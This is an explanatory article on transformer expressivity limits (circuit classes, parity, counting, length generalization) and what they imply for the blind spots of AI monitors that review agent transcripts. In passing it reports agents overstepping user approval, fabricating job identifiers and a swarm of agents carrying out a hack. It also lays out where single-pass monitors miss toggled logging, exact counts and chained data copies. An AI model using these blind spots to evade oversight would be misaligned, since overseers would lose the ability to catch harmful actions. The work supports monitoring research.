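# Transformer Expressivity Limits and the Blind Spots of AI Monitors

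## What is an AI monitor asked to compute?

An AI monitor is a model that reads the record of another AI system's work and judges whether something harmful happened. The monitored system is usually an agent, meaning a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls other software to finish a task with little human help. Its record, called the transcript, lists the messages, the agent's actions and their results in order. Most monitors are themselves language models that follow a written instruction. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this as common practice and reports that the monitor may review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Another kind of monitor, the activation probe, is a small classifier that takes a model's internal states as input instead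 of its text. Probes are newer in this role, and *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple ones are only starting to appear in production.

Most monitors are transformers, like nearly all current language models, so what a transformer can work out from a long input affects what a monitor can catch.

### Who runs monitors, and what comes out

AI developers run monitors on the agents their own staff use. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI do this, the only two companies GovAI knows to have published anything about their monitoring. After the agent has acted, a separate model reads the transcript and flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers then decide whether the flagged activity is a real concern. This offline monitoring can find a harmful action but comes too late to stop it. monika_j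 and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, call monitors the main oversight of internally deployed agents and add that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

Other monitors work live. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a monitor checks risky commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

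People are a poor substitute for AI monitors because there is too much to read and they read it badly. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. People also miss dangers when there is little to read. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers decide whether to approve an agent's commands one at a time, and slipped in a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

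A monitor returns either a verdict, such as "block" or "allow", or a suspicion score. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors, prompts them for a number from 0 to 100 and suggests treating it as the probability that the transcript contains something unethical. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 10, which worked much better than a yes or no when the false-alarm rate had to be low.

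*Back to Basics* (2026) formalizes how a monitor's score is compared with a cut-off. The transcript is a sequence of pairs $(a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_n, o_n)$, each an action and the tool's output. The monitor receives the user's task and a full or partial view of that sequence, and returns a score $s$. Whoever runs the monitor picks a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, finds the threshold $q_\alpha$ that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of harmless transcripts exceed, and sends a transcript to a human only when $s > q_\alpha$. A harmful transcript that scores at or below the threshold is a miss, and a harmless one that scores above it is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful transcripts but also causes more false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

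### How a transformer gets from a transcript to a verdict

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the transformer in the form that theorists use. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. If each action and its result take up a few hundred tokens, a log of 2,000 actions contains roughly half a million to a million tokens. The input layer then turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, by adding a vector that represents the token to one that represents its position.

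These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a step known as attention moves information between positions. For position $i$, the network computes a score against every position $j$ and converts the scores into weights $\alpha_{i,j}$, which are positive and add up to one. It then forms

$$\sum_j \alpha_{i,j} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the vector at position $j$. This is a weighted average. (In models that generate text, each position averages only over itself and earlier positions.) The weights depend on the content, so a position can put almost everything on one matching token or spread its weight evenly over the whole log.

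Suppose each action had a single vector, and one of its numbers was 1 for a deletion and 0 for anything else. Spreading attention evenly over 2,000 actions would average that number, giving the share of deletions. The result would be 0.01 for 20 deletions and 0.0095 for 19, so the two cases would differ by only 0.0005.

Each layer computes several such averages in parallel, adds the results to the existing vectors, and then transforms each position's vector separately with a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one output token. If that token is the verdict, all the information the verdict depends on has to reach that vector.

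A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a log ten times as long produces ten times as many vectors, which all pass through the same layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer log adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. This matters for any question where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

A single pass is one run through the stack, from input to one output token. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, uses many passes in sequence. The model produces a token, appends it to the input and runs again, so later passes can use intermediate results that earlier ones wrote, such as "logging is off after action 212". Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with this ability are strictly more powerful than those without it, although how much more depends on how many tokens they may write.

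Deployed monitors use both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor with two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Only if the filter's answer is to block does the model review the same input again, this time with written reasoning. On Anthropic's own traffic, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real actions that overstepped what the user had approved, though these rates are rough because the set had only 52 actions.

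The written reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the filter has already flagged, and it can clear them. It therefore does not help with kinds of danger that the filter cannot detect in a single pass.

### One log, six questions

Suppose an agent has worked overnight on a company's servers and left a log of 2,000 actions. Logging was on at the start. An earlier check has marked some of the actions "flagged" and others "cleared". The monitor's verdict could turn on any of these questions:

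| Short name | Question | What a clerk going line by line must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Did the agent ever send a password to an outside address? | Nothing, until the line turns up |
| Logging | One command turns logging off if it is on, and on if it is off. Is logging on at the end? | Whether it is on now |
| Deletions | Did the agent make at least 20 deletions? | The count so far |
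| Majority | Do flagged actions outnumber cleared ones? | Which is ahead, and by how much |
| Credential | Which credential did the agent issue and never revoke? | Every credential still open |
| Copying | Could data from a private file have reached an outside address through a chain of copies? | Every place the data may have got to |

The clerk can answer "yes" to the password question from a single line. If action 1,312 posts a password to an unknown server, the clerk can stop there, because the other 1,999 actions can't change the answer. To answer "no", the clerk has to read every line, but can judge each one on its own.

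None of the other questions works like that. If the log holds 40 switch commands, logging ends up on, and if it holds 41, logging ends up off. Removing any one command, anywhere in the log, reverses the answer. For the question about deletions, the twentieth deletion looks just like the nineteenth. A majority of one can depend on any of the marks. For the credential question, the line that issues the stray credential may look the same as the lines that issue the others, and the difference is that the stray credential is never revoked.

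The answer to the copying question also depends on the order of the actions. Suppose the agent copies a payroll file to a temporary folder at action 90, packs the folder into an archive at action 800 and uploads the archive at action 1,900. The upload command names only the archive. If the upload came before action 800, no payroll data would leave, though the log would contain the same three commands.

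The clerk's column doesn't rank the questions by how hard they are for a transformer, because a task that needs almost no memory may still be hard for one. A person could answer the logging question by flicking a light switch at each command. A transformer in a single pass doesn't go line by line, and it has a limited number of layers in which to combine all the switch commands.

These questions are more precise than a real monitor's instructions, which tend to cover harm more broadly, but they are close to what real monitors have to enforce. The default rules in Anthropic's post on auto mode cover sending internal data outside, disabling logging and mass deletion of cloud storage. If an agent writes a script that assembles a command, the monitor has to judge the assembled command from the context of the transcript. Claude Code also has a stopping rule based on a count, which returns control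 to a human after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

It is less clear how often a real verdict depends on combining many facts. In STRIDE, one of the three sources of transcripts in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, the misbehaviour typically occurs in a few tool calls or one short run of actions, and the median transcript has only about 4,500 tokens. A monitor could do well on these transcripts while being good at little beyond the password question, so high scores on them are weak evidence about the other five.

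### Four reasons for a wrong verdict

If the monitor reports that logging is on at the end of the log when it is off, the error could have four quite different causes.

The architecture may be unable to compute the answer. An architecture's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the function "is the switch on?" is outside that set, training cannot make the model compute it. Alternatively, a suitable setting may exist that training did not find. Training may instead have found weights that work only for logs about as long as the training examples. Or the trained model may track the switch correctly when asked about it, but not when told to look for anything suspicious. Or the agent may have run one of the switch commands in a session that the transcript does not cover, in which case no reader could get the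 answer from the text.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the case of missing evidence precise for monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. They imagine an ideal monitor, with perfect knowledge of how the agent behaves and unlimited capacity, and ask how much accuracy it gains from the reasoning $Z$ over the prompt $X$ alone. They prove that the gain $\delta$ satisfies

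$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)},$$

where $Y$ is the property of interest, such as cheating on a test, and $I$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already has $X$. If that quantity is zero, even the ideal monitor gains nothing.

Designers sometimes withhold evidence from the monitor on purpose. Anthropic removes both the agent's own prose and the tool outputs, because the agent could use its prose to sway the monitor and the outputs may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the identifier or made it up. The same problem could affect the credential question. If the names of new credentials appear only in tool outputs, a monitor that receives only commands may be unable to match those credentials with later revocations.

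Real monitors also fall short of the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues bound the shortfall by the sum of two terms. The information gap is the error from misjudging what output the agent's reasoning will lead to. Elicitation error is the error from misjudging whether an output has the property in question, even when the monitor can see that output. They expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, but this term combines three of the four reasons: a limit of the architecture, a failure of training, and an ability that the model has but does not use.

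There is some evidence that monitors can fail to use information they are given. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors with part of a transcript often outperform monitors with the full sequence of reasoning and tool calls. The full version contains everything in the partial one, so missing evidence cannot explain the drop. Similarly, when Anthropic tried putting the agent's messages and the tool results back in, performance on its set of overstepping actions fell.

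The monitor's misses are harder to classify. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger, such as a forced overwrite of shared code, but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier authorized it. That looks like a failure to use information in its input. But Anthropic also tried rewording the instructions and found no change that did more good than harm, so training may never have produced the necessary judgement.

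Experiments can separate some of these cases. If a short script can answer the question from exactly the text that the monitor received, that text contained the evidence. If the same model then judges the full log correctly when asked directly, it had the ability but did not use it. If it succeeds only after further training, with the architecture unchanged, the earlier training caused the failure. Showing a limit of the architecture requires a proof that every setting of the weights fails, because a failed experiment tests only one setting.

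## What can a transformer compute in one pass?

Most proofs that cover every setting of the weights compare the transformer with a circuit. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, a circuit is a network of logical gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

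Like a shallow circuit, a transformer does a lot of work in parallel and takes few sequential steps in a single pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta give this as the main reason circuits suit transformers better than older measures, which fit machines that read a text one symbol at a time.

### AC0 and TC0

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose input can be any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. AC0 is the class of problems solvable by a family whose depth stays constant as $n$ grows and whose size grows at most polynomially ($n^2$ or $n^5$, say, but not $2^n$). These circuits use NOT gates, along with AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. TC0 is defined the same way but also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

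Suppose each of the 2,000 actions in the overnight log has one bit, which is 1 if that action sends a password to an outside address. A single OR gate is then enough to answer the password question, and would be enough for two million actions. If each action instead has a bit that is 1 for flagged and 0 for cleared, a single majority gate is enough to answer the majority question. Circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute majority with constant depth and polynomial size, as Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0.

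The answer to the logging question depends on whether the number of switch commands is even, a problem called parity. Parity is also outside AC0. A circuit can compute the parity of each pair of bits, then pair up the results and repeat until one bit remains. This takes 11 rounds for 2,000 bits and more for longer logs, so the depth is not constant.

Adding majority gates makes parity easy for constant-depth circuits. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least $k$ of the bits are 1, for any $k$. The circuit has one such gate for every $k$ from 1 to $n$. Exactly $k$ bits are 1 if the gate for $k$ outputs 1 and the gate for $k+1$ outputs 0, and a final OR gate checks whether this happens for any odd $k$. The circuit is four gates deep at every input length, so parity is in TC0.

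### Replacing each layer with a small circuit

Theorists place a transformer in one of these classes by showing that a circuit can simulate it. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the argument, which Hao, Angluin and Frank first gave in this form in 2022.

If the input length $n$ is fixed and every number in the network has $p$ bits, the whole pass is a computation on bits. Theorists usually let $p$ grow in proportion to $\log n$, because numbering $n$ positions takes about $\log_2 n$ bits (11 bits for 2,000 positions).

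Most operations inside a layer involve only a few numbers at a time, such as the score between two positions or the feed-forward step at one position. An operation on $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can list the inputs that should give a 1, using an AND gate for each and an OR gate over all of them. Two 11-bit numbers have about four million combinations, so the circuit may need many gates, but the number is still polynomial in $n$. The circuit computes all $n^2$ scores in parallel, so a longer log makes it wider but not deeper.

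Averaging is harder because it combines $n$ numbers at once, and a list of all their combinations would be exponentially long. But majority gates can add $n$ numbers in constant depth, so a layer with averaging can be written as a constant-depth circuit with majority gates.

Finally, we connect the circuits, using each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs. If each circuit has depth $k$ and the transformer has $L$ layers, the total depth is $kL$. Neither $k$ nor $L$ depends on $n$, so the transformer can compute only functions in TC0.

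A simplified transformer with hard attention doesn't need the majority gates. In unique hard attention, each position puts all its weight on the one position with the highest score. Position $j$ wins if its score beats every other score, which is an AND over comparisons, and OR gates then pass on the winner's vector. Everything such a network computes is in AC0. Between the two extremes, averaging hard attention takes an even average over all positions that tie for the highest score. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known ceilings:

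| Attention | Bits per number | A single pass computes only functions in |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any number | AC0 |
| Softmax or averaging hard | Fixed | AC0 |
| Softmax or averaging hard | Growing like $\log n$ | TC0 |

Practically every deployed model uses softmax attention, so for a monitor the number of bits decides which row applies. In the earlier example, the two shares were 0.01 for 20 deletions and 0.0095 for 19. With ten bits after the binary point, both round to 10/1,024 and the difference is lost. An eleventh bit separates them, but the network needs another bit each time the log doubles in length. Real networks have a fixed number of bits, so strictly they belong in the middle row. Theorists mostly work with the last row because a network with fixed precision cannot spread its attention evenly over arbitrarily long text.

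The middle row also depends on when the network rounds. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) fixes the number of bits but assumes that the network computes each average exactly and rounds only afterwards. Under that assumption, the upper bound is instead a logic that can compare counts, which AC0 cannot do, but that is still strictly weaker than TC0. For example, it cannot recognize a string of zeros followed by equally many ones. The network in the proof encodes positions with waves that repeat every $M$ positions, so positions 1 and $M+1$ look alike. Swapping the entries at those positions breaks the pattern but doesn't change the network's output. On a log, such a network could not always tell whether every backup came before every deletion. The result covers encoders, in which every position attends to every other. A model that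 generates text attends only backwards, which gives it some information about order.

These are all upper bounds, and a given network may be able to compute much less than its bound allows. Transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the text, but a real model's vectors stay the same size.

### Parity, from impossible to four layers

In 2020 Hahn proved that no transformer with unique hard attention and a fixed number of layers can compute parity. The proof fixes some input bits so that attention locks onto them. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, even though flipping any remaining bit changes the parity. The AC0 upper bound, established two years later, gives a second proof.

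Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that two layers of soft attention can compute parity, so the limit described above is not enough to explain why transformers did badly on it in experiments. Their construction turns the count into a position. Let $k$ be the number of switch commands in an input of length $n$. The first layer takes a uniform average, which gives $k/n$. If the network encodes position $i$ as $i/n$, this value matches position $k$, so the second layer can pick out that position and read off whether $k$ is even.

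The weak point is the encoding $i/n$, because it requires the total length of the log at every position, and most positions in a model that attends only backwards don't have access to that length. Two constructions from 2025 avoid this problem but have other limitations. The first requires every position to attend to every other, and the second uses hard attention and a version of normalization (a rescaling step between layers) that can't be used in ordinary training.

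*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes these assumptions with a four-layer construction that uses ordinary softmax attention and no normalization. It also works in models that attend only backwards. The construction first divides the positions into a fixed number of interleaved groups, so that the count $k$ in each group is small compared with $n$. One layer then turns $k$ into a number $\gamma$ between 5 and 10. The next uses $\gamma$ as an exponent, averaging $i^{10}$ over all positions with weights $i^{\gamma}$. A further layer uses the result to form scores that peak sharply at position $k$, where it reads $+1$ if $k$ is even and $-1$ if it is odd. The last step combines the groups.

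Such a construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that a trained model has them. The position encoding contains $i^{10}$, which is about $10^{33}$ at position 2,000. The signals for $k$ and $k+1$ also differ by less than one part in $k^2$, or one in 40,000 when $k$ is 200. An ordinary 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits.

The same paper proves that one layer cannot compute parity, which had been an open question. The proof uses sensitivity, the number of single bits in an input whose flip would change the output. For parity, the sensitivity is always $n$. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that for a one-layer transformer, the average over random inputs is at most about $\sqrt{n}$, up to powers of $\log n$. In one layer, each attention average at the last position is a ratio of two weighted sums of the input bits. The output therefore depends only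 on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of limited degree, and an earlier theorem by Kane bounds how often flipping a bit changes such signs. The proof holds even with unlimited precision. So two layers are the minimum for parity, at least if one allows Chiang and Cholak's encoding.

Majority needs only one layer. The network computes

$$\frac{k}{n} - \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2n}$$

where $k$ is now the number of flagged actions, and answers yes if the result is positive. With 1,001 flagged actions out of 2,000 this gives 0.00025, and with 1,000 it gives −0.00025.

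Current language models have dozens of layers, so depth alone doesn't stop them from tracking the logging switch in a single pass. If a monitor gets the switch's state wrong, its training or limited precision is a more likely cause.

### Which counts a transformer can express

Parity and majority depend only on how often each kind of item occurs, not on the order. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) call these counting properties. They prove that softmax transformers can express every counting property that can be written as polynomial inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", such as "at least 20 deletions" or "uploads times deletions exceeds 100". C-RASP, a small language of counting operations that theorists use to predict what transformers learn, can express less because its conditions on counts are linear.

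The proof uses averages for everything, including multiplication. An end marker, which occurs exactly once, supplies the constants. For the deletions question, one layer computes

$$\frac{x - 19}{n+1},$$

where $x$ is the number of deletions, and checks whether the result is positive. To multiply two counts, the network first gives every position the share of uploads, $y$. Positions with a deletion keep $y$ and all the others replace it with zero, which a feed-forward network can do. The average over all positions is then $y$ times the share of deletions. Each further factor takes one more layer, so a condition of degree $d$ needs at most $d$ attention layers.

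This construction uses no information about token positions. Sälzer and colleagues also prove that computing parity requires some positional information, at least under averaging hard attention. As a count rises, the truth of a polynomial inequality can change only finitely many times, but parity changes with every increment.

They also trained small transformers to decide whether the number of b's in a string is at most the number of a's raised to the power $k$, for $k$ from 1 to 5. Each network trained on 500,000 strings of up to 500 letters. Accuracy was at least 99% on new strings of the same lengths and between 94% and 97% on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. Training can evidently find solutions for some of these properties, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on strings where the two quantities are nearly equal, which is where precision matters. With 20 deletions in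 2,000 actions, the formula above gives about 0.0005. For a product of two counts, the smallest positive value is about 0.00000025.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

To use a ceiling such as TC0 to show that a transformer fails at a task, someone must also prove that the task lies above the ceiling. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) took a more direct route. They were the first to prove a limit for transformers with any fixed number of layers without relying on an unproved assumption. Earlier results of that kind covered only one layer. Their theorem applies to decoders, the transformers that attend only backwards, which include nearly all current language models.

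The task is a chain of lookups. The input contains $L$ tables, followed by a starting value and a set of keys. The network looks up the starting value in one table, combines the result with a key, looks that up in the next table, and continues through all $L$. The tables are in reverse order, so each lookup goes further back in the text. Earlier positions can't work out the steps in advance because the keys come at the end.

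Let $H$ be the number of attention averages that each layer computes in parallel, $d$ the length of the vectors they work with and $p$ the number of bits per number. A decoder with $L$ layers cannot solve the task with $L$ tables when

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

With $L+1$ layers, a network whose size grows only as a power of $\log n$ can do the task. A model that writes intermediate tokens can do it with a single layer.

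In their proof, Chen and colleagues replace the network with a row of players, each holding one stretch of the text. Each layer is a round of messages, and $Hdp$ limits how much a player can receive. A player with earlier text can answer a request from a player with later text but forgets the request before the next round, because earlier positions in a decoder cannot receive information from later ones. Round by round, the proof collects a large set of tables that all lead to the same messages. After $L$ rounds, two of these tables require different answers, but the last player has received the same messages for both and must give the same answer.

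The theorem doesn't directly apply to the copying question, even though tracing an upload back to the payroll file also takes one lookup per copy. The keys in a log don't come only at the end, so the transformer could already record, at the position of the archive command, that the archive contains payroll data.

### From growing inputs to a real log

Nobody has shown that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals PTIME, the class of all such problems, as an open question in August 2026. Most theorists expect that a transformer can't work out a circuit's output from a written description of the circuit in a single pass, but the proof works only if TC0 and PTIME differ. Existing lower bounds on circuits don't help much. As Chen and colleagues point out, the best ones show only that TC0 circuits need slightly more than $n$ connections,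 while imitating a single attention layer already takes about $n^2$. Their own lower bound avoids this obstacle because it applies to decoders, which attend only backwards. An equally strong bound for encoders would itself be a breakthrough about circuits.

The big complexity theory results of autumn 2026 don't change what we know about this question. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that computing the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of a matrix, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. In the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow explains that this implies no separation for circuits built from logical gates, because arithmetic circuits may be much weaker. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes a bound that does concern logical gates. It shows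 that the number of gates needed to decide whether all items in a list are different must grow like $n$ times a power of $\log n$. That bound is still polynomial, whereas placing a problem outside TC0 requires showing that constant-depth circuits for it need more than polynomially many gates. Researchers are still working on lower bounds even for threshold circuits with only two layers of gates, and *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) made progress on these in March.

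These theorems are conditional, and their assumptions could turn out to be false. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow the best algorithms for certain logic problems must be. Many conditional results had relied on it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% in response, then raising it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

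Even the unconditional theorems are about inputs that grow without limit. For logs of exactly 2,000 actions, parity is one finite function, and a big enough circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates computes it. Because parity is outside AC0, circuits of any fixed depth and polynomial size must fail at some input length, but that length may be far beyond any real log. For a network with only two layers, where $H$ is 64, $d$ is 128 and $p$ is 16, $Hdp$ is 131,072, and the bound by Chen, Peng and Wu guarantees failure once $n$ reaches $131{,}072^{256}$, a number with more than 1,300 digits.

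No real text comes close to that. Someone running a monitor can learn from this theory that 19 deletions become harder to distinguish from 20 as the log grows, because the gap between them shrinks like $1/n$ while precision stays fixed. The theorems don't determine whether a given model starts to fail at 50 actions or at 50,000, because that depends on its weights and number format.

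## Why does training miss solutions that exist?

Four layers are enough to compute parity at every input length, but a real monitor gets its weights from training. Training starts with random weights and measures the network's error on a batch of examples, a number called the loss. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Training can therefore only reach weights through a series of small improvements. In experiments, transformers learn majority easily and parity with great difficulty.

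### How many items can flip the answer

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difference to the questions themselves. Average sensitivity is the expected number of single flips that would change the answer when a coin toss decides every item:

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\},$$

where $x$ runs over all inputs of length $n$ and $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with item $i$ flipped.

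If 101 actions are each marked flagged or cleared, flipping any mark changes whether the number of flagged actions is even (parity), so the average sensitivity is 101. Flipping one mark changes whether flagged actions outnumber cleared ones (majority) only when the split is 51 to 50. Random marks split this way about 15.8% of the time, and then flipping any of the 51 marks on the larger side reverses the result. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore about 0.158 × 51, or 8. With 2,001 actions, the average sensitivity is 2,001 for parity but only about 36 for majority, because majority's grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

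Average sensitivity is a poor guide to sensitivity on any particular log. When 1,001 actions are flagged and 1,000 are cleared, clearing any one of the flagged actions reverses the majority, so the majority function is highly sensitive on that log even though its average sensitivity is low.

### A solution in a narrow pit

As with 19 and 20 deletions, a single flip changes an attention average by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network has to magnify that difference until it determines the output. It can do this with very large numbers, as the four-layer construction does in its position encoding, or with layer normalization, which divides the entries of a vector by their standard deviation. If the entries are almost equal, their standard deviation is close to zero, so dividing by it makes small differences large.

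Let $B$ be the total magnification from normalization, $H$ the number of attention averages per layer, and $C$ a quantity that depends on the size of the weights and encodings. Hahn and Rofin prove that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \ge \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

For parity, the first term on the right is $\sqrt{n / \log n}$, which rises from about 5 at 100 items to 33 at 10,000, so either the weights or the magnification must keep growing as the input gets longer. For majority, the term shrinks, so the inequality imposes no constraint on average, though a related bound requires extra magnification on inputs that are nearly tied.

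Strong magnification is fragile. It needs vectors whose entries are almost equal before normalization, and a small random change to the weights will almost certainly push them apart. The divisor then grows, the magnification collapses, and the network computes a different and much less sensitive function. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by the sharpness

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\, \big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2,$$

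the expected squared change in the output $T$ when a random step $\Delta$ of fixed small size moves the weights $\theta$. As inputs get longer, the sharpness of a network with outputs of +1 and −1 is eventually at least about $as_n(f)/n$, however small the step. (The theorem needs vectors with more than 12 numbers per layer of depth, which ordinary models easily satisfy.) For parity that ratio is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that ignores its input and always outputs 0. For majority the ratio goes to zero.

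A network that computes parity on long inputs is therefore at a narrow minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights in almost any direction raises the loss sharply. Training is unlikely to reach it. A network with slightly different weights may also perform well at the training length but fail on longer inputs, where the same small error in the weights has a larger effect.

To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained small two-layer transformers on parity, majority and two easier functions at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each. They kept the runs that reached a very low error, added slight noise to the weights and measured the sharpness. Sharpness rose by about 0.05 per extra item for parity and by 0.0018 for majority. By length 30, parity's sharpness was close to the theoretical value of 1. In 39 successful parity runs at length 25, sharpness jumped when the loss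 fell to zero.

They also trained networks on part of the truth tables of random yes-or-no functions of ten bits, then used the networks to predict the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones. If a monitor's training examples fit more than one rule, the same bias would push it towards a rule in which single actions matter less.

The theorem describes the shape of the loss for infinitely long inputs, but not the path training takes through it. It also covers only encoders, which attend in both directions, while most monitors cannot attend to later tokens.

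Training does sometimes find a solution to parity at moderate lengths. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2-like networks on random strings of 100 bits, and the best of 20 runs got over 99% accuracy. The networks had to output the parity after every bit, so their training also covered short inputs, which may have helped. But accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from one half, and it fell sharply on longer strings. Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks were counting the 1s and then looking up whether the count was even. A random string of 100 bits rarely has more than 65 ones, so the training data has few examples from which a network could learn that 80 is even. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state one item at a time, kept perfect accuracy in the same tests.

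### C-RASP and the promise of longer inputs

Length generalization means staying correct on inputs longer than those in training. A monitor needs it when real transcripts are longer than its training examples. Sensitivity explains why parity is difficult, but theorists also wanted a general test of which tasks allow length generalization. The most successful so far is the counting language C-RASP.

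A C-RASP program is a list of definitions that apply at every position $i$ of the input. A line may count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, compare two counts, or combine conditions with "and" and "not". The value of the last line at the last position is the answer. This program decides whether flagged actions outnumber cleared ones:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{flags}(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\ \text{flagged}(j) \\
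\mathit{clears}(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\ \text{cleared}(j) \\
\mathit{ahead}(i) &:= \mathit{clears}(i) + 1 \le \mathit{flags}(i)
\end{aligned}$$

On the log "flagged, cleared, flagged", the counts at the end are 2 and 1, and since 1 + 1 ≤ 2, the answer is yes. The program does not depend on the length of the log.

No C-RASP program computes parity. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, even for a richer version of the language whose programs can also use nearby positions and repeating patterns of positions. Such a program can tell whether position 212 is even, but not whether the number of switch commands up to it is even. It also can't find the most recent command of a certain kind at an arbitrary distance. If the log had separate commands for "logging on" and "logging off", the last of them would determine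 whether logging is on at the end, but no C-RASP program could compute this.

The theorem of Huang and colleagues connects C-RASP programs to an idealized form of training. For each $n$, the learner is given the correct answer for every possible input of length up to $n/2$. Among the transformers that can read inputs of length $n$ and fit all these answers perfectly, it picks the simplest, or nearly so, under a penalty on layers, precision, large weights and attention between distant positions based only on their distance. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every $n$ above some threshold $N_0$, the chosen transformer is also correct on all inputs of length between $n/2$ and $n$.

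The proof works by elimination. If a program exists, the penalty stays below a fixed limit, and only finitely many algorithms fit under that limit. Each incorrect algorithm fails on some input of finite length. Once training covers inputs up to the length of the longest one, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training uses only a sample of inputs and may settle on a poor fit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real network will succeed. Nor does the lack of a program prove that a network will fail on test inputs only twice as long as the training inputs. For parity, the evidence of failure at that length comes from experiments. The theorem also covers models with learned position encodings or none, whereas many current models use rotary encodings, which rotate vectors by an angle that depends on position. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With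 Transformers*, argue from a later result that the same failures should occur with rotary encodings.

### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem shows that $N_0$ exists but doesn't give its value. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives explicit lengths for shallow programs. For one-layer programs, such as the one for majority, the training strings need only be about as long as the square of the program's largest constant.

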